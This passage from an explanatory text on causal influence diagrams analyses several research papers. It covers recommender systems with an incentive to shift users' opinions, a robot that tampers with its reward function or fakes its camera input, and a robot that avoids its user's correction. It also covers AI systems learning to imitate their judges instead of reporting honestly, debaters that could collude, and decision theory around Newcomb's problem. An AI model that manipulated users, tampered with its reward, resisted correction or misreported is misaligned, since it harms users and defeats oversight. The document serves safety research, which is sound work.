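To remove the incentive to change opinions, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model predicts the clicks from the posts and the model of the user's original opinions. In the new diagram, only those two nodes have arrows into the utility. Posts still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads out of the influenced opinions, so no path to the utility passes through them. Because the graphical criterion is sound, the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on those opinions, whatever numbers are attached to the diagram.

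In the panda example, the predicted number of clicks is 0.97 for five cat posts and 0.66 for five panda posts, so the recommender shows cats. The full results of the tests are:

| Variable | Possible incentives when real clicks are the utility | Possible incentives when predicted clicks are the utility |
|---|---|---|
| original opinions | value of information, response | response |
| model of those opinions | value of information, response | value of information, response |
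| influenced opinions | instrumental control | none |

The repair has a drawback, shown in the top row. Once the recommender has its model of the user, it gains nothing from learning her actual opinions, even if the model is wrong about her.

The user's opinions can still change after the repair, which removes an incentive to change them in a particular direction. As the reader with the panda example points out, if every available post changes people's opinions, then whichever post the recommender shows will change them too.

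The prediction must also be about the user as she was before earlier posts affected her. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the click model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own. The same reader thought that using only one post per user would work, but would leave much less training data and might make the recommendations much worse.

### Where the click model comes from

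Kenton and colleagues show that this last detail can make the fix fail. Designers commonly fit a click model to past behaviour, which includes the effects of earlier recommendations.

The panda example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the platform once had five panda posts to show to 100 users like this one. All 100 saw the first link, and 40 clicked on it. Only those 40 saw the other four links, and they clicked on all of them. The records therefore contain 200 clicks on 260 panda links, a rate of 77 per cent. A click model fitted to these records rates pandas above cats, so the repaired recommender shows pandas. If pandas had not changed anyone's opinion, the rate would have been 40 per cent, and the recommender would show cats.

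The policy therefore depends on how users react to posts. A mechanised causal graph of the system has an arrow from the mechanism for influenced opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and another from that mechanism to the recommender's decision rule. The labelled diagram can't show this dependence, because it has the same nodes and arrows whether the designers fit the click model to all past clicks or only to the first post each user saw. Translating the mechanised graph into a game graph removes the first arrow because neither of the mechanisms it connects belongs to a decision, as in the example of the kettle and the hard water.

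This doesn't refute the soundness theorem, because with the click model held fixed, the recommender gains nothing by changing this user's opinions. But it shows her pandas only because pandas changed the opinions of earlier users, which is the kind of behaviour the designers wanted to prevent. Kenton and colleagues interpret the dependence as goal-directed influence on users. They also think *Agent Incentives* probably assumes a different way of obtaining the click model. They object that the diagram fits either reading, although the two lead to opposite conclusions about safety.

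They conclude that this kind of analysis is reliable only when no mechanisms except those of decisions have incoming arrows. They consider this condition often reasonable, since researchers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent. It seems less reasonable when a learned model computes the utility, because the model depends on whatever produced its training data. To check the condition, a modeller has to ask how each equation came about, which the labelled diagram doesn't show.

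### Data that cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Gorman had raised a different objection to an earlier version of the repair. In their example, a mobile game sells items by matching a new player against a much better one who has an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames the loss on not having the weapon, and buys it. To stop this, the designers could reward the matching system for what the player would buy if the match had not changed her ranking of the weapons.

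Suppose a longsword and a flashy mace are equally useful, but the mace costs more. A player who faces the mace comes to overrate it. She also starts to learn how to fight with one:

| The player | Her ranking | What she learns to use | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| faces a longsword | both weapons equal | a sword | the longsword |
| faces a mace | the mace is better | a mace | the mace |
| faces a mace but keeps her old ranking | both weapons equal | a mace | unknown |

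The repaired reward depends on the last row, which never occurs in the data. The system could predict that players buy the weapon they rank highest, with price deciding between equals, or that they buy the one they have learned to use. Both rules fit every observed purchase. If the system learns the first rule, it predicts that she buys the longsword and has no reason to manipulate her, but if it learns the second, it predicts that she buys the mace and behaves as it did before the repair.

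More data might include a few people in the last row, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then treat every player according to what this artist did.

One of the researchers Armstrong and Gorman had criticised replied that a variable without a control incentive isn't necessarily safe from influence, because the agent may still change it as a side effect. The researchers had added "instrumental" to the concept's name for this reason. Armstrong and Gorman's side answered that the problem is more dangerous than that, because the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The exchange ended with the researcher agreeing that there might be subtleties here.

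The new name corrects a misreading of the concept but doesn't answer the objection. The graphical test takes the equation for predicted purchases as given, while Armstrong and Gorman argue that the data may not determine it. As another commenter noted, their example doesn't refute the test itself. Like the criticism from *Discovering Agents*, it concerns an equation, and the graph shows only an equation's inputs.

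### A robot that can alter its reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise a reward computed by a program called the reward function. This program usually runs on a computer in the same world as the agent. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) ask what happens if the agent can change the program.

In their example, a robot moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each time step is

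θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area),

where each θ is either 1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the initial values are the wrong way round. If the robot visits the user's square, the user corrects both values. Each θ also has a square of its own, and the robot reverses its sign by stepping there.

In an ordinary influence diagram, the reward function is part of the equation for the utility node, where no action can reach it. Here it becomes a chance node at every time step. Write Θ₁ for the reward function at the start and Θ₂ for the one a step later. The diagram now contains the path

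first action → Θ₂ → reward at step 2,

so the robot may have an instrumental control incentive on its own reward function. In the grid, the best policy is to make both values 1 and collect everything. A diamond and a rock in the goal area then earn 2 per time step, although the designers would have given 0.

A labelled diagram can therefore represent one embedded part of an agent as an ordinary variable. The modeller still has to say which part of the world is the reward function. Otherwise, the robot has only stepped on a square that leads to more reward, and nothing in the diagram marks this as tampering.

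### Judging the future by the current reward function

One solution, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007), is for the robot to evaluate its plans with the reward function it has when it makes them. At the first step, it maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ₁) over future states S_t, instead of the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). The robot can't change Θ₁, because it comes before the first action. In the diagram, each reward now has an arrow from Θ₁ instead of Θ_t, so no arrow runs from Θ₂ to a reward.

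But Θ₂ still determines what the robot will try to achieve at the second step. Its actions at different times now serve different reward functions, so the diagram needs a separate agent for each step. It contains a longer path:

first action → Θ₂ → second action → later state → reward according to Θ₁.

A robot that plans with this in mind has a reason to preserve its reward function. In the grid, it avoids the user and both θ squares, and it gathers rocks because its mistaken reward function rewards them.

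Alternatively, the robot can choose its first action as if it would keep using Θ₁ for all later actions. The diagram for this plan has a single agent and no arrow from Θ₂ to the second action, so no path through Θ₂ leads to a reward. This robot has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the θ squares. In the grid, the user corrects the robot and it gathers diamonds.

| How the robot plans | Path through Θ₂ to a reward | What it does in the grid |
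|---|---|---|
| maximises the reward it will receive | direct | makes both values 1 and gathers everything |
| uses Θ₁ and foresees that its goals may change | through its later action | avoids correction and gathers rocks |
| uses Θ₁ and ignores that its goals may change | none | accepts correction and gathers diamonds |

The diagram in the last case is deliberately false as a model of the world because it omits the arrow from Θ₂ to the robot's second action. That action will depend on Θ₂, so a causal model needs the arrow to predict the robot's behaviour. The influence diagram represents the imaginary future the robot uses to evaluate its first action. It correctly shows that the robot has no reason to resist correction, but anyone who used it to predict the second action would wrongly expect the robot to keep gathering rocks.

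Which kind of planning is better depends on the purpose. A robot that foresees changes to its goals will protect its reward function from them. This is useful when the reward function is good and the change would be an accident, but the robot will also resist its users' attempts to fix a bad one.

### What stays outside the diagram

The conclusion about the robot that accepts correction depends on two missing arrows. Its reward function must not affect the world except through the robot's actions, and the reward at each step must depend only on the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues note that the first condition can fail if others can read the reward function, in which case the robot may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

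Judging by the current reward function also doesn't prevent the robot from giving that function misleading input. In another version of the grid, the reward depends on how many diamonds the robot's camera shows in the goal area, and the robot can in effect stick pictures of diamonds on the lens. Its current reward function counts these pictures as diamonds. To represent this, the modeller has to add a node for the relation between the world and the camera image.

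One remedy is to base the reward on the robot's beliefs about the world instead of on the image. But the robot might then alter the model that produces its beliefs. The diagram therefore needs a node for this model too, and the robot has to plan with the model's current version. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly.

The modeller can move one part of the robot after another into the graph in this way, but the part that chooses stays in the decision node. The analysis assumes that the robot can "freely select" its actions, so it doesn't cover, for example, a robot that damages its own planning software. It also doesn't help designers choose the right reward function.

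### A current use

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use causal influence diagrams to study whether training can make an AI system report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. In one example, a system learns to say whether code is correct, and a human engineer judges its answers. The diagram has no arrow directly from the code's correctness to the utility, because the reward can depend only on the answer and the engineer's judgement. If the engineer is always right during training, honest answers earn the same reward as the answers the engineer would believe. The two kinds of answer differ later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favour any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others,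 it may produce one that imitates the engineer. Such methods therefore can't guarantee honesty, but the proof doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

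## An actor and a critic: how many agents a system contains

Before applying the tests for incentives, the modeller must decide how many agents the diagram contains. This can be hard for a learning system with several parts, and the choice can change which incentives the tests find. The actor-critic learner, a common design in reinforcement learning, is one example. Its critic estimates how much reward each action brings, and its actor takes the action with the highest estimate.

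### A learner in two parts

Kenton and colleagues use a version that acts once per run. The action A leads to a state S, which determines the reward R. Q is the critic's list of estimates, with one number for each action, and Y is the estimate for the action the actor takes. The actor maximises Y. The critic wants this estimate to match the reward, so it maximises

W = −(R − Y)²,

which is 0 when the estimate is right and negative otherwise.

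Suppose the first action brings a reward of 1 and the second brings nothing. An experimenter then swaps the rewards:

| What changes | Critic's estimates | The actor takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 and 0 | the first action | 1 |
| the rewards are the other way round | 0 and 1 | the second action | 1 |
| the same, but with the critic held at its old estimates | 1 and 0 | the first action | 0 |

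In the last row, the actor still gets a Y of 1, so it has no reason to change. The actor responds to the critic, which responds to the world. The mechanised causal graph therefore has arrows from the state and reward mechanisms to the critic's decision rule, and from there to the actor's decision rule. No arrows go directly from the state or reward mechanisms to the actor's decision rule.

The terminal edges run from the mechanism for Y to the actor's rule and from the mechanism for W to the critic's rule. The labelling algorithm therefore finds two agents with different utilities. It labels the reward as a chance node, even though the whole learner is designed to obtain it.

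### Three diagrams of one learner

In 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, privately used this case to question whether influence diagrams are a reliable guide to incentives, as Kenton and colleagues report. The learner tries to influence the state and the reward, because it chooses whichever action leads to more reward. But it seems reasonable to treat the actor as machinery that carries out the critic's advice, so a modeller might draw A as a chance node and make the critic the only agent. The only path that follows the arrows from Q to W then runs through Y, so the graphical test finds no instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the learner isn't trying to influence either.

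Kenton and colleagues reply that their experiments would have exposed the mistake. If the experimenter changed Y so that the actor scored highest for choosing the lowest estimate, the actor would choose differently. It would stop responding to such changes if its action no longer affected Y. The actor therefore adapts in order to influence Y, which makes A a decision.

| Diagram | Who maximises what | Incentive to control the state or the reward |
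|---|---|---|
| two agents | the actor maximises Y, the critic W | the single-agent test doesn't apply |
| critic only (mistaken) | the critic maximises W | none found |
| one agent, with Q, Y and W left out | the learner maximises R | possible |

The two-agent diagram is correct but doesn't yet answer the safety question. The single-agent test again finds nothing when applied separately to the actor and the critic, since the actor's only path to its own utility goes straight from A to Y. Kenton and colleagues say that a suitable test for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic, and that nobody has developed one. The single-agent test does give the expected warning on the coarse diagram, A → S → R, because the state and the reward lie on the path from the decision to the utility.

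The reply therefore answers only part of the objection. It explains why the critic-only diagram is wrong, but an analyst who draws the correct diagram in full detail still gets no warning.

### Labels depend on the variables in the model

The reward is a chance node in one correct diagram and a utility node in another because the experimenter tests for an arrow by holding every other variable in the model fixed. If the model includes the critic, the critic's estimates stay fixed when the experimenter swaps the rewards, so the actor doesn't respond. If the model leaves the critic out, the critic revises its estimates and the actor changes its behavior, so the experimenter draws a terminal edge from the reward's mechanism to the actor's rule.

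The same thing happens in any model. If a modeller leaves out a utility node but keeps its parents, the parents become utility nodes, and if a modeller leaves out a decision node but keeps its children, the children become decision nodes.

For example, a model of the mouse on the ice could leave out the variable for whether the mouse gets the cheese. Only its direction and the square it reaches remain, and the mouse's rule for choosing a direction still responds to the ice. The square has no children to disconnect, so the arrow from the ice is terminal and the square is a utility. In this model, the mouse seems to want to be in the right-hand square. The model's predictions are correct until someone moves the cheese. The mouse then changes direction, and no variable in the model explains why.

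Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which a workshop then builds:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, whether the reading is correct | blueprint | correct reading |
| thermometer, whether the reading is correct | thermometer | correct reading |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

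In the first row, the thermometer's mechanism is how the workshop turns blueprints into thermometers, and it doesn't change if people start measuring temperature on a different scale. In the second row, the mechanism is whatever determines which thermometers exist, including the designer, and it does change with the scale. The two models therefore don't contradict each other, although they label the thermometer differently.

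Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a frame. Labels depend on the frame, but once the modeller has chosen one, experiments determine the labels. The critic-only diagram is therefore wrong, because it includes all six variables but mislabels two of them, A and Y. Experiments don't determine which frame to choose. Kenton and colleagues advise using variables the modeller knows how to measure and change, and they warn that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds an agent.

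### Shared and indirect goals

The procedure can miscount agents even when the variables are suitable. Kenton and colleagues describe two cases, both of which violate their assumption that each agent's decisions and utilities form a separate connected group.

The labelling algorithm fails in one example where a robot helps a human. The human knows her preferences, but the robot can only infer them from what she does. Both want the same outcome, so they share a utility node. Terminal edges connect this node to all their decisions, so the algorithm merges the human and the robot into one agent. Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is still correct and only the labelling is wrong.

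They suggest that a condition about memory might distinguish one agent from two. Suppose a human points at a cupboard because she wants tea, and a robot responds. The best rule for the robot's response depends on her rule for pointing, and her best rule depends on the robot's, which forms a loop. The decisions of a single agent that remembers enough don't form such a loop. A loop could therefore indicate two agents, although a single forgetful agent might also produce a loop.

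The procedure also misses agents that affect their own utility only through someone else's response, like the host who cooks to attract a dinner guest. In Kenton and colleagues' version, Alice's choice affects Bob's utility but not her own, while Bob's choice affects his utility and hers. Bob's best rule may depend on Alice's, which gives her an indirect route:

Alice's rule → Bob's rule → Bob's choice → Alice's utility.

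The procedure assumes that each agent treats the others' rules as given, which excludes agents that use this route. It therefore labels both Alice's choice and her utility as chance nodes. Which learning systems would discover the indirect route is an open question.

### When a group counts as one agent

Kenton and colleagues didn't explain why the critic may be left out of the coarse diagram. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) argue that it may be left out, and give a general definition under which a group is a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. Their definition depends only on behaviour, whereas many philosophers require the members to share intentions or think about one another.

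To make the definition precise, Jørgensen and colleagues change the mechanised model so that each mechanism follows a function of the other mechanisms. Hammond and colleagues had used a relation, which could permit several rules. Jørgensen and colleagues also let these functions depend on each other in a loop, so the model can still have several solutions.

Utilities also become functions of the ordinary variables instead of separate nodes. Suppose one person wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. If each utility had its own node, nobody could change one without changing the other, because both are functions of the number of bicycles. This connection is logical rather than causal, so an arrow between the nodes would misrepresent it.

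An agent is a mechanism node that responds rationally to some utility function, whatever the other mechanisms are. The modeller chooses the standard of rationality, which is usually best response.

By itself, this definition counts everything as an agent, because any behaviour is a best response if all outcomes have equal utility. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes a rock but not the kettle that boils more slowly in places with hard water, because the kettle's behaviour varies and is still a best response under a constant utility function. Kenton and colleagues' test for terminal edges excludes the kettle, but with the newer definition, the modeller has to check that the utility function rules out some behaviour.

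The remaining step is to compare a detailed model with a simple one. The modeller matches each variable in the simple model to one or more detailed variables, and may leave some detailed variables out. One translation, τ, turns detailed values into simple ones, and another, ω, turns changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the simple ones. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change y that ω can translate,

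τ(outcomes of the detailed model under y) = outcomes of the simple model under ω(y).

If there are several equilibria, the simple and detailed models must have the same set of them. The abstraction is strong if every setting of the simple model's mechanisms also corresponds to some change in the detailed model. Wentworth similarly required that, for a cloud to be drawn, physical changes have the effects that the simplified graph predicts. A group counts as one agent when a valid simple model represents it by a single node and that node is an agent.

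Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out collective agency. A node in the simple model can't be a non-trivial agent if the abstraction is strong, the simple model preserves every distinction in what the node observes, and none of the mechanisms behind the node ever responds to other mechanisms.

The condition about observations is necessary. Suppose a greenhouse vent always opens above 25 degrees, but the simple model records any temperature above 20 as "warm". In a mild summer, most warm days reach 22 degrees and the vent stays shut, while in a hot summer most reach 28 and it opens. In the simple model, the vent's rule for warm days seems to have changed, although the vent still opens above 25 degrees.

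### Why the critic can be left out

For the actor-critic learner, the proof is a short substitution. Call the actions 0 and 1, and the states 0 and 1. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities that the two actions lead to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in the two states. An accurate critic estimates

Q₀ = (1 − s₀)r₀ + s₀r₁ for action 0, and

Q₁ = (1 − s₁)r₀ + s₁r₁ for action 1.

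The actor takes action 1 if Q₁ is at least as high as Q₀. These estimates are the expected rewards, so the actor does what a reward-maximising agent would do for all values of s and r. A model with only the action, the state and the reward is therefore a strong abstraction of the full one, and its single agent maximises the reward.

The result covers only changes that the simple model can represent. Freezing the critic isn't one of them, because the simple model doesn't include the critic. If someone freezes the critic and then swaps the rewards, the simple model predicts that the learner will switch actions, but the learner won't.

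The result also assumes that the critic's estimates are accurate for actions the actor never takes. The critic's utility W doesn't require this, since it depends only on the accuracy of the estimate for the action taken. Suppose the rewards have just been swapped, and the critic has learned that the first action now earns 0. It still rates the second action at 0 too, because the actor hasn't tried it since the swap. If the actor breaks ties in favour of the first action, neither the actor nor the critic can gain by changing alone, and the learner earns 0 forever. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude this equilibrium by writing accurate estimates for both actions into the critic's equation. A real learner would have to try the second action occasionally before the one-agent description became correct.

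Finding a collective agent is also different from combining two decision problems. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) defines a way of joining models in which a single agent makes all the decisions and maximises the sum of all the utilities. This suits a consumer who saves in one period and spends in the next, because the same person makes both decisions. The paper leaves models with several agents to future work. If we pooled the actor and critic in this way, the resulting agent would maximise Y − (R − Y)². If the reward were certain to be 1, its estimate Y would be 1.5, because raising Y up to that point adds more to the total than the growing error takes away, whereas the actual learner's estimate is 1. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) lets a modeller add or remove players as an intervention, but the modeller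 still has to list the players at the start.

### Two friends and two cafés

A shared utility doesn't always make two agents into one. In an example adapted from Jørgensen and colleagues, two friends want to meet but can't contact each other. Meeting at the old café is worth 1 to each of them, meeting at the new one is worth 2, and missing each other is worth 0.

If each friend plays a best response, the game has two equilibria in which neither randomises, one at each café. A friend who expects the other at the old café does best to go there too. A single agent who controlled both friends would always send them to the new café. The two-agent and single-agent models have different sets of solutions, so the friends are not a collective agent under best response. The labelling algorithm of Kenton and colleagues would nevertheless merge them.

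The answer changes under another standard, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality. Each friend chooses as if the other would learn of the choice and respond to it. Both then go to the new café, as a single agent would choose for them. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the friends can count as one agent whatever value each meeting has, provided they break ties in the same way. If the two cafés were equally good, the friends could otherwise reasonably pick different ones.

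First-mover rationality also covers the dinner host. A host who expects the guest to hear about the food has a reason to cook well, so the cooking can count as an agent's action. In both cases, the number of agents depends on both what the participants want and how they reason about each other.

### Countries as agents

People often talk about what a country wants. Jørgensen and colleagues use a simulation to test when this is a good way to predict what countries do. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen's utility has the form

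aq − bq² − dT²,

where q is the country's own pollution, T is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d vary between citizens. Taxes or campaigns can reduce a citizen's a, which makes pollution less attractive. The detailed model finds an equilibrium among all the citizens. The simple model treats each country as an agent with a utility of the same form, and a neural network learns to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences.

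Jørgensen and colleagues compare three voting systems. In the first, payments make it worthwhile for citizens to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. In another, the median vote wins. In the third, a randomly chosen citizen decides. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before any taxes or campaigns:

| Voting system | Average error of the simple model | Average error of the baseline |
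|---|---|---|
| honest reports with payments | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

When citizens report honestly, each country is exactly an agent, because its citizens' utilities add up to a function of the same form. The error of 0.062 therefore comes only from estimation. The error is nearly as low for the median vote, but for the random dictator the simple model is worse than the baseline.

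These figures are weaker evidence of agency than they seem. In the simple model's equilibrium, a country's pollution is

q = α/2 − δT,

where α measures how much the country likes to pollute and δ how much it responds to the total. For any pollution levels whatever, setting α = 2(q + δT) for each country makes those levels an equilibrium. The network can adjust every country's α and sees the changes for all 1,000 citizens. It could therefore match any outcome that depends on these changes in a learnable way, even if the countries pursued nothing. The same problem arose with the toddler and the light, whose behaviour a utility function could always explain if it was allowed to vary with her model.

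The network fails to predict the random dictator's result because that result depends on a draw the network has no access to. The simulation therefore shows mainly how predictable each voting system is. A stricter test would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration and a proof of concept, and say they preferred simplicity to realism.

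The main motive for this work is the possibility that several AI systems could together form an agent with goals that none of them has individually. One safety proposal has two AI systems debate each other while a human judges which is right. This depends on the two systems staying opponents, so a proof that they can't form a collective agent would give some assurance. The existing theorem can't provide that proof for debaters that learn, because it applies only when the parts never adapt. The definition also covers only systems that have reached an equilibrium, which excludes agents that are still learning or whose strategies keep cycling.

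## Newcomb's problem: a predictor that has modelled the decision maker

The two friends who wanted to meet did best when each chose as if the other would learn of the choice and respond. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a player must decide whether to reason similarly about a response that has already happened.

The decision maker can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one. The open box contains $1,000, and the closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor has studied her and put the million in the closed box only if it expected her to take that box alone. It predicted earlier players' choices correctly 99 per cent of the time. The predictor has now left, and she can't change what is in the closed box.

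### Evidence and effects

She could ask how much she should expect to have, given each choice. Players who take one box find it full 99 times out of 100, and players who take both find it full once:

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

This calculation conditions on the action, so it treats her choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

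She could instead work out what her choice will change by intervening on the action. Let p be the probability that the closed box is already full. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

Evidential and causal decision theory both recommend the action with the highest expected utility, but evidential decision theory calculates it by conditioning on the action, and causal decision theory by intervening on it. As a result, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box and causal decision theory recommends taking both. Evidential theorists point out that players who follow their advice nearly always leave as millionaires. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, each of whom leaves $1,000 behind for no benefit.

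### Where to put the correlation

A causal influence diagram of the problem has a decision node for the choice, a chance node for the prediction and a utility node for the money, with arrows from the choice and the prediction to the money. There is no arrow from the choice to the prediction, because the decision maker can't change what is in the box by changing her mind at the last moment. There is also no arrow from the prediction to the choice, because that would be an information link and she can't see into the box. The prediction therefore has the same probability whatever she chooses, so the best policy is to take both boxes, and the diagram leaves out the predictor's 99 per cent accuracy.

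*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares three graphs that include the link between the choice and the prediction. The simplest is a Bayesian network with an arrow from the choice to the prediction. This arrow isn't causal, so the network gives wrong results for interventions.

Another graph, whose arrows are all causal, adds a node for the player's disposition, with arrows to both the choice and the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues stress that their models are not influence diagrams, because the choice has a probability table. If we turn the choice back into a decision node, the arrow from the disposition becomes an information link. The best policy ignores the disposition and takes both boxes, which removes the correlation between the choice and the prediction. Suppose half of all players have a disposition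 to take one box. The predictor still fills the box for 99 per cent of this half, but every player now takes both, so its predictions are right only half the time.

The mechanised graph needs no separate node for a disposition, because the player's decision rule is already a variable. Her rule affects the money in two ways:

decision rule → choice → money

decision rule → how the predictor predicts → prediction → money

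The predictor's mechanism fills the box with probability 0.99 if her rule is to take one box, and 0.01 if her rule is to take both. The choice itself still has no effect on the prediction.

### What the player imagines changing

MacDermott and colleagues show that different decision theories ask different questions about this one graph. Write D for the choice, M_D for the decision rule and U for the money:

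| Decision theory | What the player works out | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| evidential | E[U, given D = d] | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| causal | E[U, given do(D = d)] | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |
| functional | E[U, given do(M_D = r)] | 990,000 | 11,000 |

Conditioning on the choice gives her information about her rule, and therefore about the prediction. Intervening on the choice removes the arrow from the rule to the choice, so she learns nothing about the prediction. Intervening on the rule, as functional decision theory does, changes both the choice and the prediction.

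The theories can agree on every fact in the graph. To measure the effect that causal decision theory uses, an experimenter could recruit similar players and assign each an action at random, in a way the predictor can't foresee. Those assigned to take both boxes would get $1,000 more on average. If the experimenter instead assigned decision rules at random before the predictor studied the players, those with the one-box rule would get $979,000 more on average. Both results are correct, and the graph doesn't determine which should guide someone standing in front of the boxes.

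*Embedded Agency*, a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, gives a more ordinary example. Someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer will not hire an applicant whose policy is to steal whenever she can, though a guard who steals once on an unpredictable impulse may get away with it. If the applicant learned about theft only by trying it at random moments, she would learn the effect of a single theft, but not that a policy of stealing would keep her from being hired.

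### Transparent boxes and twins

In another version, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put the million in one of them only if it expected her to take that box alone on seeing it full. If she sees that it is full, evidential decision theory now recommends taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does, because her choice can't give her any more evidence about money she can already see.

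But players who would do this rarely see a full box. Before the predictor studies them, the two rules are worth

take both on seeing it full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

take one on seeing it full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

where the player takes the $1,000 whenever the other box is empty. A follower of either theory would gladly commit herself in advance to taking one box. Updateless theories recommend acting as she would have committed herself to act, without any actual commitment. For this, as MacDermott and colleagues show, she has to evaluate rules instead of actions and also ignore what she has observed.

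The prediction must concern the decision maker's rule. If the predictor had to foresee whether she would take one box, she could make every prediction wrong by taking one box only when it is empty. The graph would also contain a loop, because the choice and the prediction would depend on each other. Making the prediction depend on the rule instead removes the loop.

"Changing the rule" can mean making a physical change or a logical one. In one example, two players run the same program, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A physical change could affect how the program runs on one player's computer and leave the other's alone. A logical change affects what the program does wherever it runs. Functional decision theory uses the logical sense, so it recommends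 cooperating.

MacDermott and colleagues combine these options into six theories:

| Theory | Closed box | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| evidential | one | both | cooperate |
| causal | both | both | defect |
| functional, but using observations | one | both | cooperate |
| updateless evidential | one | one | cooperate |
| updateless causal | one | one | defect |
| functional | one | one | cooperate |

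(One sentence of their paper says that causal decision theory takes one box when the boxes are transparent, but their table and their reasoning give both.)

Updateless evidential decision theory gives the same answers here as functional decision theory and needs only ordinary statistics about players and their rules. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for the latter.

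### Functional decision theory and its critics

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. A player and a good predictor's model of her are related in the same way, because both compute what she will do. The paper calls this relation subjunctive dependence, which excludes coincidences such as both calculators being pink.

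They use the relation to separate Newcomb's problem from a case in which a correlation should not affect the decision. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Simple evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, since smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Causal decision theory recommends smoking for people who enjoy it. Functional decision theory does too, because the lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision. It therefore recommends both smoking and taking one box in Newcomb's problem. More refined versions of evidential decision theory also recommend smoking, but then they recommend taking both boxes.

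William MacAskill observed in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many people in the "rationality community" took the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not. However, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented the theory in a leading philosophy journal.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that nobody knows how to carry out the supposition the theory requires. If her function returns "one box", that is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it returns "both" means supposing something impossible. In ordinary logic, everything follows from an impossibility, so it would follow that the closed box is empty and also that it contains a million.

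Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the lack of a theory here is the main drawback of their proposal. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This comparison works best while the player doesn't know what her function returns. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can say, even in principle, which experiment would measure the effects of a logical intervention.

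Schwarz asks why the player shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, since that is possible. If we read this supposition as a physical intervention on her decision rule, we get updateless causal decision theory. That theory recommends taking one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't make the twins cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

Schwarz also finds some of functional decision theory's recommendations absurd. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under the theory, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers can foresee who will refuse and usually leave such people alone. Schwarz replies that this is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed, although he admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

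Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that people who follow their theory end up richer. Schwarz answers that this depends on whom we compare. Players who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more if we compare only those who see a full transparent box, but players who would take one box leave with far more if we compare everyone who enters the room. The first comparison corresponds to intervening on the choice and the second to intervening on the rule, so choosing between them means settling the original disagreement.

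Functional decision theory also sometimes does worse by its own standard. Schwarz imagines a man who would be miserable if he had children but is very glad to exist. His father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory ruled out having children, the man would probably not have been born, so he has to have children if he follows it too. If he follows causal decision theory instead, he can stay childless and has a better life.

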